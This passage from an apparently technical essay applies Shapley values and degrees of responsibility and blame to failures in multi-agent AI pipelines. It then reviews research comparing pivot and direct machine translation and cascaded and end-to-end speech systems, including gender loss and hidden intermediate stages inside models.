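Naming only one step doesn't show an engineer when two faults contributed to a failure. One alternative is the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a result among the players who produced it. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes how to apply it to teams of language models, with each agent as a player. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses it to allocate responsibility for failures.

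To apply it to a single run, take the n faults as the players. For any set S of them, let v(S) be 1 if the run fails when only those faults are present, and 0 if it succeeds. The Shapley value of fault i is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that does not include i. This is less forbidding than it looks. Start with a flawless run and add the faults one at a time, in every possible order. In the examples here, a fault's Shapley value is the share of orders in which adding it turns success into failure.

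The original five-step run fails only if the researcher takes the wrong year and the checker misses it, so fixing either fault prevents the failure. The faults can be added in two orders, and in each the fault added second causes the failure, so each fault has a value of one half. In the run without a checker, the wrong year and the wrong exchange rate are each enough to spoil the answer, so both need fixing. In that run the fault added first causes the failure, and each fault again has a value of one half.

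The degree of responsibility separates the two cases. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define it as

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause alone. Something that is not a cause has degree 0. They illustrate the idea with an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, any one supporter could have reversed the result, so k is 0 and each has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before a single vote mattered, and each supporter has degree one sixth.

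In the original run, correcting either fault would have made the answer right, so each has degree 1. Without a checker, correcting the year makes a difference only if someone also corrects the exchange rate, so k is 1 and each fault has degree one half. The degrees need not add up to one. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), which applies the measure to teams of AI agents and robots, stresses that a degree is not a share of the responsibility.

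In a third version, the researcher takes the wrong year, the analyst uses the wrong exchange rate, and the checker misses both errors. Assume that a rejection would have led the team to correct both. The checker's lapse causes the failure in four of the six possible orders, those in which at least one of the other faults comes before it. The table gives the results under each definition.

| Run | Earliest decisive error, if later steps are correct | Earliest decisive error, if later steps repeat their errors | Earliest inevitable step | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
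|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong year, missed by checker | Step 2 | Step 2 | Step 5 | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Wrong year and wrong rate, no checker | Step 2 | None | Step 2 | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Wrong year and wrong rate, both missed by checker | Step 2 | Step 5 | Step 5 | Checker 2/3, others 1/6 each | Checker 1, others 1/2 each |

The degree of responsibility is probably the most informative of these measures for an engineer deciding what to repair. In these examples, a degree of 1 means that one repair would have prevented the failure, so the engineer can choose the easier repair or the one likely to prevent more failures elsewhere. A degree of one half means that two repairs are needed. An engineer who doesn't know this might fix the researcher, see no improvement in the rerun, and wrongly discard the fix. The same could happen in the entangled version of Frau Meyer's call, which has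 errors in both recognition and translation.

The Shapley value suits other purposes, such as dividing a fixed repair bill or a reward, because the shares add up to the whole effect. In the third run it also identifies the checker. But a step's value can be one half whether one repair is enough or two are necessary.

These halves assume that removing a fault puts a correct action in its place. In Shah's method, the model chooses again and may make the same mistake. Shah tested a case in which the run failed only if two steps both went wrong, and each step went wrong 30% of the time when the model chose again. The exact Shapley values are 0.455 each, and the method estimated 0.44 and 0.45. If either fault alone had been enough to cause failure, the values would have been 0.245 each, because choosing again at both steps would still leave at least one error in 51% of runs. So the Shapley value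 can distinguish the two cases when components may err again, but an engineer would need to know the error rates to interpret it.

One problem with the degree of responsibility is that it depends on how the investigator models the run. If the writer at step 4 had somehow written the correct figure, the answer would have been right, so a test that considers only alternatives makes the writer a cause with degree 1. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by testing only mistakes. Du and Chen keep such a component in the analysis but flag it as a conduit, a component that accurately passed on what it received.

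A less obvious problem arises when two researchers send the writer the 2023 figure and the writer uses whichever message arrives first. In a causal model that includes only the sending of the messages, each researcher has a degree of responsibility of one half. If the model also includes which message the writer used, the researcher whose message came second is no longer a cause. The other researcher's degree rises to 1 if the investigator may consider a case in which the first message is missing and the writer still ignores the second. If that case is too far-fetched, the degree stays at one half. Chockler and Halpern work through the same structure with two children throwing rocks at a bottle. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of cause that takes into account how normal an alternative is.

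### Blame and what an agent knew

All of these measures use facts that may have come to light only after the failure. Chockler and Halpern reserve the word "blame" for a measure that depends on what the agent believed before acting. It is the average of the degrees of responsibility in all the situations the agent thought possible, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one:

degree of blame = Σ Pr(s) × (degree of responsibility in situation s).

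Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. Each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have it. The one with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10.

The heating firm that switched off the read-back function before Frau Meyer's call is another example. Suppose callers would have corrected any wrong time read back to them, so that switching off the function has degree of responsibility 1 whenever the translation model gets a time wrong. If the firm believed this would happen in one booking in a thousand, its degree of blame for a wrong booking is 0.001. If the maker's warning had put the risk at one in twenty and the firm had believed it, its degree of blame would be 0.05. The higher estimate would make the firm's degree of blame fifty times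 greater but would not change what caused the missed appointment.

A firm that never read the warning could plead ignorance, and its degree of blame, calculated from what it actually believed, might be close to zero. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same defence for a doctor who did not know that a drug was dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. A lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known, because the side effect was well documented, and should have measured the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high if it is calculated from the beliefs the doctor should have had. The formula works with either set of beliefs, and the court decides which one applies.

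For an AI component, the closest equivalent to these beliefs may be the information it received. The writer at step 4 received only a figure in dollars, with little to suggest an error, whereas the checker received the accounts and instructions to compare them with the answer. The checker's degree of blame is much higher if each component is judged by what it should have known.

Even this measure omits much of what people ordinarily mean by blame. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and the other actions it could have taken, though they consider both necessary for a moral judgement. Du and Chen add a test of duty, under which a component is culpable only if it broke a rule that applied to it and the breach contributed to the harm. By that test, the checker is culpable for approving the wrong year if it was told to compare the answer with the accounts, but not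 if it was told only to correct the grammar.

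## Controlled comparisons: translating through a pivot language or directly

A pivot chain, such as Korean to English to Italian, can use two separate models or run one multilingual model twice. In the basic version, the second step receives only the English sentence.

Pivoting through English greatly reduces the parallel text that engineers have to find. A set of 100 languages has 9,900 possible translation directions, but only 198 of them have English at one end.

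To measure how much translating through a pivot language reduces quality, an experimenter would compare a pivot chain with a direct system on the same language pair, using equal amounts of training data and models of equal size. Equalizing the data is hard because direct parallel text is usually scarce. If each system trains on whatever text exists, the pivot chain normally gets more. A comparison with unequal data can show which system to build, but it can't isolate the loss caused by the extra step.

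### A comparison with equal data

Dabre, Imankulova and colleagues (2021) came close to the ideal comparison in *Simultaneous Multi-Pivot Neural Machine Translation*. They trained all their models on 200,000 sentences from a United Nations collection that has each sentence in Arabic, French, Spanish and English. Direct translation from Arabic to English scored 34.0 BLEU. The chain through French scored 27.5 and the one through Spanish 25.1, which is 6.5 and 8.9 points lower, even though each chain used two models and the direct system used one.

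Using both pivots together recovered some of the loss. One model translated the Arabic into French, another translated it into Spanish, and a third read both translations. For each English word it wrote, the third model summarised the relevant parts of the French sentence as a list of numbers, A₁, and those of the Spanish sentence as A₂. It then combined them as

A = wA₁ + (1 − w)A₂,

with a new weight w between 0 and 1 for every word. This system scored 29.9, which is 2.4 points better than French alone but still 4.1 below direct translation. A second pivot helps when one translation is clear where the other is wrong or ambiguous. French and Spanish are closely related, so a more distant pair of pivots might have complemented each other better.

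The gap was much wider in live translation, where a system has to start before the sentence is complete. Dabre and colleagues made each component wait for a fixed number of words or word fragments, and in a chain these waits add up. With a total wait of eight words or fragments, the direct system scored 31.1, the best French chain 16.1 and the best chain with both pivots 20.1. The best French chain had a wait of two in its first component and six in its second, and swapping them lowered its score to 12.8.

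This is good evidence that an extra step lowers translation quality, but it covers only one language pair, one type of text and a small training set. It also doesn't test the usual reason for pivoting, which is to use additional data, because neither pivot came with any.

### Comparisons with unequal data

Tan, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *A Study of Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, used a collection of translated TED talks as they found it. They chose 17 Indo-European languages other than English and trained 272 direct models, one for each direction. They then trained 34 models into and out of English, enough to build a pivot chain for each of the 272 directions.

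The pivot chain outperformed direct translation on 81.7% of pairs whose languages belonged to different branches of the family, such as Germanic and Slavic. Within a branch, direct translation did better on about 45% of pairs, even though nearly all the direct models had less training text than the corresponding chains. The pivot chain's advantage also tended to grow with the amount of extra training text it had.

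For some closely related languages, a direct model trained on a small amount of text outscored the chain through English. From Danish to Swedish, the direct model trained on 17,098 sentence pairs and scored 28.85. The chain scored 26.79, although its first component trained on 44,925 pairs and its second on 56,646. From Bosnian to Macedonian, the direct model also scored higher, by a similar margin, with only 1,692 pairs.

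A year later, Fan, Bhosale and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond English-Centric Multilingual Machine Translation*, tackled the shortage of direct text by searching the web for matching sentences. They assembled 7.5 billion pairs, covering 2,200 directions among 100 languages. They then trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model twice, for the same number of steps, once on the whole collection (the many-to-many model) and once on only the pairs that included English (the English-centric model).

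The two models translated into and out of English almost equally well, but their average scores differed widely on about 2,500 directions that did not involve English.

| System | Route | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Many-to-many model | Direct | 15.9 |
| English-centric model | Through English | 10.4 |
| Separate models for each language pair | Direct | 8.3 |
| English-centric model | Direct | 5.7 |

The many-to-many model beat the English-centric model by 5.5 points when the English-centric model pivoted, and by 10.2 when it translated directly. Text without English made up 74% of the many-to-many model's training data and none of the English-centric model's, so the 5.5-point gap does not isolate the effect of pivoting.

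The table also shows that the English-centric model, with its data and size unchanged, scored 4.7 points higher when translating through English than when translating directly. It was trained only on language pairs that included English, so its training covered both steps of the pivot route but not direct translation between two other languages.

Fan and colleagues checked whether the many-to-many model did better only because it had seen more distinct text. They compared the models after shorter training, equivalent to one pass through the English data, and the many-to-many model still scored 9.4 to the pivot chain's 5.1. It also led by 18.5 to 12.4 on language pairs for which it had no direct text. They suggest that it benefited from the extra text in each language that came from other pairs.

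A cleaner test of chaining would have the many-to-many model translate both directly and through English, but the comparison doesn't include its scores through English. The results of Tan and colleagues and of Fan and colleagues therefore depend on how much data was available as well as on chaining. The practical lesson for an engineer in 2020 was to translate directly if there was enough parallel text between the two languages, or if there was a little and the languages were very similar, and otherwise to pivot.

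### An error with no faulty component

Average scores don't show what goes wrong in individual sentences. A Spanish speaker's gender, like the Czech narrator's, can disappear in English. A woman says "me sentí alienada" and a man says "me sentí alienado", but both become "I felt alienated", so the second component has to fill in a gender that the English doesn't specify.

Cabrera and Niehues (2023), in *Gender Lost In Translation*, measured how often translations preserve a person's gender. They trained three models on translated TED talks, the first using only language pairs that included English, the second only pairs with German, and the third only pairs with Spanish. None of the models was trained on French paired with Italian. Each translated 278 sentences from French to Italian and the same 278 from Italian to French, both directly and through its pivot language. The source sentence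 always revealed the person's gender.

The score is the share of gender-marked words for which the model produced exactly the expected form. Both a word with the wrong gender and a suitable synonym count as failures, so a score of 20% doesn't mean that 80% of the words had the wrong gender. The table covers sentences in which speakers referred to themselves.

| Bridge language | Women, through the bridge | Women, directly | Men, through the bridge | Men, directly |
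|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19.2% | 20.2% | 48.7% | 48.2% |
| German | 18.4% | 15.1% | 49.8% | 51.1% |
| Spanish | 29.4% | 23.8% | 45.7% | 50.6% |

Spanish preserved women's gender much better than English did. Cabrera and Niehues had expected German to help as well, because German nouns have grammatical gender, but it did no better than English. This is probably because German adjectives don't change form in sentences like "ich fühlte mich isoliert" (I felt isolated), which a man and a woman would both say. To preserve gender, a pivot language has to mark it on the particular words that need it.

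The English chain did far better when speakers described somebody else, as in "my dad felt alienated", where the English usually makes the gender clear. It scored 39.8% for feminine forms in these sentences, about twice its score when women described themselves.

The guesses were also mostly masculine. Across all the sentences about women, the English chain produced the wrong, masculine form more often than the right, feminine one, by 4.9 percentage points. Sentences about men lost so little accuracy because a component that usually guesses masculine is usually right about them.

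Suppose a Frenchwoman's sentence is translated into Italian through English and comes out with a masculine adjective. As with the Japanese word for "brother", each translation is correct in itself, so an investigator looking for a decisive error would find none, and an auditor who tested each component separately could pass both. The fault lies in the decision to pass only the English sentence to the second component, because English adjectives do not mark gender.

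The second component is biased toward guessing masculine, which places nearly all the harm on women. But this bias can't be blamed for all the errors, because an unbiased guess would still be wrong half the time.

Besides passing on the French original, the builder of the chain could use an earlier method that Cabrera and Niehues describe. The system puts a phrase such as "she said to them" before a sentence, translates the two together and then deletes the phrase. In a pivot chain, the phrase would carry the gender through the English if somebody already knew the gender.

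Removing the intermediate English sentence was not enough by itself to preserve the speaker's gender. The model trained on English pairs scored only 20.2% for women when it translated directly, even though the French source marked the gender. It had only been trained to translate into or out of English, so training probably did little to teach it to carry a speaker's gender from French to Italian.

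### Pivots as extra evidence

Some newer systems supplement a direct translation with others made through a pivot language. In *A Single Model Ensemble Framework for Neural Machine Translation using Pivot Translation*, Oh, Noh and Jung (2025) translated Korean into Italian with NLLB, a multilingual translation model. Direct translation scored 16.27 BLEU and translation through English scored 14.77, but they had trained the direct model further on about 358,000 Korean–Italian sentence pairs.

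The ranking of the pivot languages also depended on the measure. Of the three pivots, English scored highest on BLEU, ahead of Spanish and Portuguese, but lowest on COMET.

GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, then received the Korean sentence with its direct translation and its translation through English, and merged the two translations. The merged version scored 18.02 BLEU, compared with 15.11 for GPT-4o translating alone. COMET rose only slightly, from 85.93 to 86.19. Llama 3, a smaller model, scored only 13.85 BLEU when it merged the same two translations, less than either translation alone.

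In one example, a Korean verb could mean seeking advice or asking oneself. Translating alone, GPT-4 wrote the Italian for "we have sought advice", which was wrong in context. Given three candidate translations, it correctly wrote the Italian for "we asked ourselves". The merging model also has the Korean original, so the data processing inequality does not prevent it from recovering information that a pivot sentence lost.

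Oh and colleagues also tried selecting one of four candidates instead of merging them. When an automatic quality estimator chose the candidate for each sentence, the translations scored 15.61 BLEU, which was worse than using the direct translation every time. A selector that compared the candidates with the human reference scored 17.77. Good translations were often among the candidates, but the estimator did not reliably pick them.

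Another approach puts a pivot sentence in the prompt. In *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?*, Ramasethu, Garg and colleagues (2026) asked two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to translate English into Konkani, an Indian language with few digital resources. They also gave the models a translation of each sentence into Marathi, a better-documented relative of Konkani. For Tunisian Arabic, they supplied a translation into Modern Standard Arabic.

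The added sentences made little difference. Without examples, the models often wrote something like Marathi or Hindi instead of Konkani. A few example translations raised one model's score from 1.3 to 29.6 on chrF++, which mainly measures overlap in character sequences. Adding the Marathi sentence raised it only to 30.3, and lowered the other model's score from 21.3 to 17.7. None of the differences that Ramasethu and colleagues tested between prompts with and without a pivot was statistically significant.

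The pivot sentences came from an existing parallel collection, so they contained no machine errors. In a real chain, a model would write the Marathi sentences, and its mistakes would probably make the results worse.

### Translating the prompt into English

Developers use English as a pivot for tasks other than translation. They translate a user's prompt into English, let a language model do the task, and translate the answer back if necessary. *Beyond English* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) divided prompts into the instruction, the text to work on, any worked examples and the requested answer. It tested 24 combinations of translated and untranslated parts on most tasks, across 35 languages, using GPT-3.5 and other models of that period.

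A mixture usually did best, often with the instruction in English and the text in its original language. This result is weaker than it first appears because Mondshine and colleagues report the best of 24 combinations for each language, tested on 250 examples. The best of 24 will usually beat any two chosen in advance, even if some of the differences are due to luck.

The effect of translating everything depended strongly on the task. For Hindi, the gains that Mondshine and colleagues report imply that full translation raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from about 0.40 to 0.59 when it had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. When it had to answer a question by quoting a passage, full translation lowered its score from about 0.62 to 0.29.

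Translation generally preserves whether one sentence follows from another, so the model can use its better English without losing much. But translating an English answer back into Hindi may produce different words from those in the passage, so an answer that must quote the passage can fail the test even if the model found the right place in the text.

These figures, like those for GPT-4o, come from models several generations old. Current models handle many more languages well, so translating the prompt may help them less, but the problem with quotations would remain.

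### Pivots inside a single model

In the Irish-to-Chinese example from *New Trends for Modern Machine Translation with Large Reasoning Models*, DeepSeek-R1 worked through "Ní leor teanga amháin" word by word in its written reasoning and arrived at "One language is not enough". It then considered several Chinese translations of the English sentence.

DeepSeek-V3 produced the same Chinese sentence without such reasoning, so the final output doesn't show whether a model wrote an English version first. The example also doesn't show how often reasoning models pivot or whether the English sentence affected the answer. One way to test its effect would be to change that sentence and let the model continue from there.

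Models that write no intermediate text may still pass through something like English. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Wendler and colleagues had Llama 2, a model trained mostly on English, translate single words between two other languages. When they converted the model's internal states at intermediate layers into words, they often got the English equivalent.

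Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in another test of Llama 2. They examined what each layer contributed when the model translated the German or Russian word for "book" into Chinese. In layers 16 to 26 of the model's 32, the contributions resembled the model's representation of the English word more than its representations of the word in the other languages, and the resemblance faded in the last layers. They propose that the model uses a "bridge-translation" process. The hypothesis is reasonable, but this part of the evidence concerns one word, and a resemblance to English doesn't prove that the model needs the English-like state to reach its answer.

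Al Ali and colleagues looked for the same process in newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, using 44 languages. They measured alignment, which is how similarly a model represents a sentence and its translation. If a model translates directly from Korean to Italian, the alignment between those two languages should predict its performance. If it goes through English, Korean-English and English-Italian alignment should predict its performance better.

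They needed a measure of quality that would be comparable across target languages, and used

log [p(y|x)/p(y)],

where x is the source sentence and y the model's translation. It records how much more probable the translation becomes when the model has the source sentence. They then looked for the weighted combination of the three alignments that best predicted this measure. The alignment between source and target received little or no weight, so nearly all the predictive value came from the two alignments with English.

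For seven pairs of closely related languages, the result was reversed, and the alignment between source and target received 84–88% of the weight. Similarly, when Tan and colleagues trained separate models, direct translation did best between similar languages. But seven pairs is a small sample, and shared vocabulary may have affected the measurements.

The main result has another possible explanation. Al Ali and colleagues found that languages well aligned with English also tend to be well aligned with other languages. Alignment with English may therefore partly indicate how well a model handles a language, whether it translates through English or directly. The results also varied with the measure of quality. For one version of Gemma 3, considering source-target alignment as well as source-English alignment raised the correlation with a standard translation score from 0.78 to 0.83. That analysis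 did not include alignment between English and the target.

If hidden pivots are common, the difference between chained and direct translation is less sharp. A direct system can share a weakness with a pivot chain, such as a tendency to lose distinctions that English doesn't make. Comparisons between the two would then understate the harm of going through English, because some of it would affect both systems. A similar question arises about hidden transcripts in speech models.

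But a hidden pivot doesn't have to lose as much information as an English sentence does. A reasoning model still has the Irish original when it writes the Chinese, and the later layers of a network can use information from the source. An internal state may resemble the English "I felt alienated" and also record that the speaker is a woman.

| Where the pivot occurs | Is the source still available for the final output? | Can an auditor read the pivot? |
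|---|---|---|
| Between two translation runs | Not in the basic version | Yes |
| In written reasoning | Yes | Yes, if the developer discloses it |
| In internal states | Yes | Only by interpreting the model's numbers |

An auditor who suspects that a pivot chain has lost a speaker's gender can add it to the English sentence and run the second component again. With a hidden pivot, the auditor would have to find which of the model's numbers represent the gender and change them without disturbing anything else. Responsibility is easier to assign in one respect, because a single supplier made the whole model and cannot blame the maker of another component.

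## Controlled comparisons: cascades and end-to-end speech systems

End-to-end speech systems skip the transcript and keep the speaker's tone of voice. If error propagation were the main weakness of cascades, an end-to-end system with similar training should translate better. In *Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation*, Sperber, Neubig and colleagues (2019) called avoiding error propagation an obvious advantage of end-to-end systems, but noted that earlier comparisons had given conflicting results. Since then, end-to-end systems have matched or beaten cascades, but not consistently.

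### Better and worse transcripts

Sperber and colleagues trained a direct model and a cascade on 162 hours of Spanish telephone calls with transcripts and English translations. With all 139,000 sentences, the direct model scored 35.30 BLEU and the cascade 32.45. With half the sentences, the cascade led 26.52 to 24.68, and it stayed ahead on smaller sets. Translating speech in one step is harder to learn, so it probably takes more examples.

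The direct model also depended more on speech paired with translations. When the researchers kept only 35,000 of those pairs but all the transcripts and text translations, the direct model trailed by 9.1 points, even though extra training tasks let it learn from that other data too.

They then altered the transcripts inside the systems and measured how far the translations moved. In one test they replaced the recogniser's output with a human transcript. In another they added random substitutions, insertions and deletions at a rate of 10%. The direct model could not take part because it has no transcript to alter, but two designs between a cascade and a direct model could. Both write a transcript and train as a single system:

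- In the two-stage model, the translating part receives the internal numbers from which the first part produced each letter of the transcript.
- In the attention-passing model, it receives only a summary of the stretch of audio behind each letter. If the letter is wrong, the summary may still describe the right sound.

| System | Human transcript | System's own transcript | Own transcript with added errors |
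|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 58.15 | 32.45 | 25.67 |
| Two-stage model | 56.60 | 34.36 | 28.81 |
| Attention-passing model | 40.70 | 35.31 | 31.96 |
| Attention-passing model that also passes on the two-stage model's numbers | 58.29 | 36.70 | 30.48 |

The cascade gained 25.7 points when given the human transcript and lost 6.8 from the added errors. The plain attention-passing model gained 5.4 and lost 3.4. The prediction was therefore right about the mechanism, in that transcript errors do more harm when the translation depends more directly on the transcript. But low sensitivity to these errors does not by itself make a system good, since the combined design in the last row was almost as sensitive as the cascade and still gave the best translations from its own transcripts.

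Removing the transcript helped less than predicted. Recognition errors lowered the cascade's score by 25.7 points, and the direct model scored only 2.85 points higher than the cascade, about a ninth of that loss. Although the direct model didn't rely on a transcript, it still had to make out words spoken over a telephone line.

### Competitions and large tests

These were small models by current standards. Thirty-two teams entered the 2025 IWSLT campaign (Abdulmumin, Agostinelli and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the IWSLT 2025 Evaluation Campaign*). Papi and colleagues report that cascades outperformed direct systems in both the 2024 and 2025 campaigns, especially cascades that combined a strong recogniser with a large language model.

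Some of these cascades now use more than one candidate transcript. In *KIT's Offline Speech Translation and Instruction Following Submission for IWSLT 2025*, Koneru, Züfle and colleagues (2025) ran several recognisers and had a language model merge their transcripts, using the rest of the document as context. A second step then refined the translation. The extra stages give the cascade more chances to correct an error.

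*MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (Iranzo-Sánchez, Mas-Mollà and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 results as a reason for entering another cascade for live translation. In early tests on English talks, the team kept its previous recogniser and replaced the translation model with a much larger language model. The German translations rose from 86.85 to 91.09 on XCOMET, a learned measure related to COMET, but fell from 60.23 to 58.89 on the character-based measure chrF. The rule for when to release each word had also changed, so the XCOMET gain may not be due entirely to the new model.

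Competition entries differ in data, size and tuning, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the transcript. Papi and colleagues compared 22 systems more systematically, on 16 benchmarks covering 13 language pairs and nine conditions. Twelve systems were cascades, four were direct translation models, and six were speech language models, in which an audio encoder turns sound into numbers that a language model can process. The last two types do not need a transcript. The table gives each type's best score on ordinary speech, measured with a version of XCOMET that needs no reference translation.

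| Benchmark | Best direct model | Best cascade | Best speech language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS, from English | 88.6 | 93.6 | 94.7 |
| FLEURS, into English | 88.3 | 92.8 | 93.5 |
| CoVoST2, from English | 87.4 | 88.9 | 87.7 |
| CoVoST2, into English | 83.9 | 85.4 | 85.2 |
| European Parliament, from English | 77.1 | 92.5 | 91.8 |
| European Parliament, into English | 86.4 | 88.3 | 87.4 |
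| WMT videos, from English | 26.6 | 66.2 | 66.3 |

The direct models were clearly weaker on most of these tests. The best cascades and the best speech language models were never more than 1.2 points apart. Papi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that people agree with the ranking about 90% of the time when two systems differ by 2 points, so these gaps are too small to show much about which type is better. The table also favors the cascades slightly, because it picks the best of twelve cascades but only the best of six speech language models. Most of those six did worse than the cascades, and only Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni reliably came close.

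Results for the more difficult conditions were mixed.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Gender | No type was best overall |
| Accents | Results depended mainly on the part that processes the audio |
| Two languages in one sentence | Voxtral did best, closely followed by cascades that used the Whisper recogniser |
| Stuttering and repetition | Voxtral, DeSTA2 and the Whisper cascades lost least |
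| Names and technical terms | Cascades with the Tower+ translation model did best, followed by Qwen3-Omni |
| Background noise | Speech language models held up best, except Spire |
| Emotional speech | Cascades did better than all the end-to-end systems except Qwen3-Omni |
| Long recordings | Voxtral and cascades with the Canary or OWSM recogniser lost almost nothing, while DeSTA2 and Qwen2-Audio lost over 90% of their scores |

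Cascades make it easier to trace such patterns to a component, because researchers can replace one part and keep the other. One test compared how well systems identified male and female characters from the content of a sentence. With Whisper as the recogniser, the gap in favour of male characters was 26.1% when Gemma 3 translated and −3.9% when Tower+ did. Replacing Whisper with Seamless barely changed these figures (26.5% and −3.1%), so the bias came from the language model.

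Five native speakers also rated 60 items for each of eight language pairs. They gave an average of 81.7 out of 100 to a leading cascade, 80.4 to Voxtral and 78.3 to the direct model Seamless. But when Papi and colleagues compared different systems' translations of the same sentence, the automatic scores correlated only weakly (0.15) with the human ratings. Automatic scores may be adequate for ranking systems, but they are poor evidence that one particular translation is worse than another.

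Except for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the comparison included only models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, so that other researchers could repeat it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about as well as the best open models on a subset of the tests. Today's largest commercial models could rank differently.

### The same language model in both systems

A cascade may beat an end-to-end system just because it contains a better language model. To reduce this problem, Papi and colleagues also built four cascades around Qwen3, the language model underlying Qwen3-Omni. On ordinary speech, Qwen3-Omni scored higher in 24 of 26 comparisons, though it never beat the best of the four cascades by more than 1.4 points. This suggests that processing speech directly gives a modest advantage, at least for this model. But Qwen3-Omni had received additional training to integrate speech, so the comparison does not isolate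 the effect of skipping the transcript.

Billa compared individual answers because two systems can have the same average score and still fail on different inputs. Billa paired each of three speech language models with a cascade in which Whisper transcribed the audio and the speech model's underlying language model answered. If a speech model uses only the words, it should give the same answers as its cascade, including the same wrong ones.

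Some agreement would occur by chance, so Billa used Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p₀ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where p₀ is the share of inputs on which the systems agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

Ultravox and its matched cascade agreed with a kappa of 0.93 when they sorted news stories into four topics. If they used all four topics equally often, they gave the same answer for about 95% of stories. Their kappa was 0.78 on common-sense questions and 0.75 on film reviews. Two cascades that differed only in the size of their Whisper recogniser had kappas of 0.93 to 0.98 on these tasks.

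Matching the language model made a large difference. When Billa compared Ultravox with a cascade that used a different language model, kappa on the common-sense questions was only 0.65. An auditor could easily have mistaken the difference between the language models for an effect of removing the transcript.

High agreement could simply mean that both systems are usually right, so Billa looked at the inputs that both got wrong. On news topics, Ultravox and its cascade chose the same wrong answer in 96% of these cases, compared with a third expected by chance. On the common-sense questions, the figure was 85%, compared with a quarter by chance.

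On news topics, 81% of the joint errors came with a correct transcript, so they arose in the language model. For instance, both systems classified a story about a partnership between Cisco and Microsoft as business instead of science and technology. Neither a better recogniser nor a switch to Ultravox would have corrected the answer. Some of these errors might be better described as disagreements with the answer key, since a partnership between two companies is also business news.

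Other joint errors began with the sound. In one case, a question about "a mountie at a subway" became one about "Amante", which removed the clue that the setting was Canada, and both systems answered New York instead of Toronto. Ultravox made the error that a bad transcript would have caused, even though it had no transcript from a separate recogniser.

By contrast, Qwen2-Audio's kappa with its matched cascade ranged from 0.54 to 0.85 on the same three tasks. Matching the language model hardly raised kappa, and on film reviews lowered it from 0.62 to 0.54. For detecting sarcasm in television clips, kappa was only 0.05, but Qwen2-Audio was right just 52.8% of the time on a question with two possible answers. Qwen2-Audio did not simply behave like a cascade, but the difference brought little benefit.

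An important limitation of these results is that Billa used synthetic voices for the news, reviews and common-sense questions. Natural speech is less regular and might produce more transcription errors or give an end-to-end model more useful information beyond the words.

### Looking for a transcript inside the model

Two systems could give the same answers for different reasons, so Billa also examined the speech models' internal states. The first method, the logit lens, passes the numbers at an intermediate layer through the model's final step, which converts numbers into words. In Ultravox, hardly any recognisable words appeared in the early layers. By the last layer, 34% of the decoded words and word fragments occurred in the true transcript. For a recording that mentioned the "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the decoded text included "the House of Commons in July".

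Billa then gave this decoded text to a separate copy of Ultravox's language model and asked it to do the same task. On news topics, the copy agreed with Ultravox at a kappa of 0.943, slightly higher than the Whisper cascade's 0.933 in the same test. A few words such as "football" or "stocks" are often enough to identify a topic. Kappa was only 0.14 on film reviews and 0.25 on common-sense questions. The decoded text had probably lost details that those tasks need, such as the word "not", though Ultravox itself still had enough information to do them well.

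This shows that the model contains something like a rough transcript, but not that the model uses it. Billa tested this by erasing information from the internal states while the model ran. Erasing the information that best predicted the words reduced accuracy on news topics from 82.9% to 0.0% in Ultravox and from 80.6% to 0.0% in Qwen2-Audio. Erasing an equally large random set of numbers left Ultravox at 78.9%.

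The erasure test is less conclusive than it appears from these figures. Accuracy also fell to zero on film reviews, where a model that had lost only the words of the review should still be able to guess between two answers and be right about half the time. The erasure seems more likely to have stopped the model from producing usable answers at all, especially since Billa also applied it while the model was writing its answer. The test shows that the models need their internal representation of text, but they need it to write answers as well as to understand speech.

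The shared errors and the decoded text are good evidence that Ultravox has a hidden intermediate stage resembling a transcript, much as some translation models seem to have a hidden English pivot. The evidence is weaker for Qwen2-Audio, and Billa did not examine the internal states of the other two speech models. An end-to-end model with such a stage can misrecognise a word there and carry the error forward, as a cascade can, but it produces no transcript in which an auditor could see the error.

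### Background noise

The comparisons' results conflict most on the effect of noise. Billa mixed the recordings with babble, the sound of several people talking at once. At 0 decibels, where the babble is as loud as the speaker, the main cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy on the three tasks that depend only on words. The end-to-end models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on film reviews and common-sense questions. On film reviews, Gemini 2.0 Flash led the cascade by 2.0 points with clean audio but trailed it by 5.6 with babble, a reversal of 7.6 points. The two systems used different language models, which could partly explain the reversal.

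Papi and colleagues found the opposite for translation. Babble lowered every system's score by at least 38%, but five of the six speech language models handled it at least as well as the cascades. The researchers inspected the outputs and found that recognisers often invented text in the noise. The language models in the cascades had no access to the audio, and passed on these errors or made them worse.

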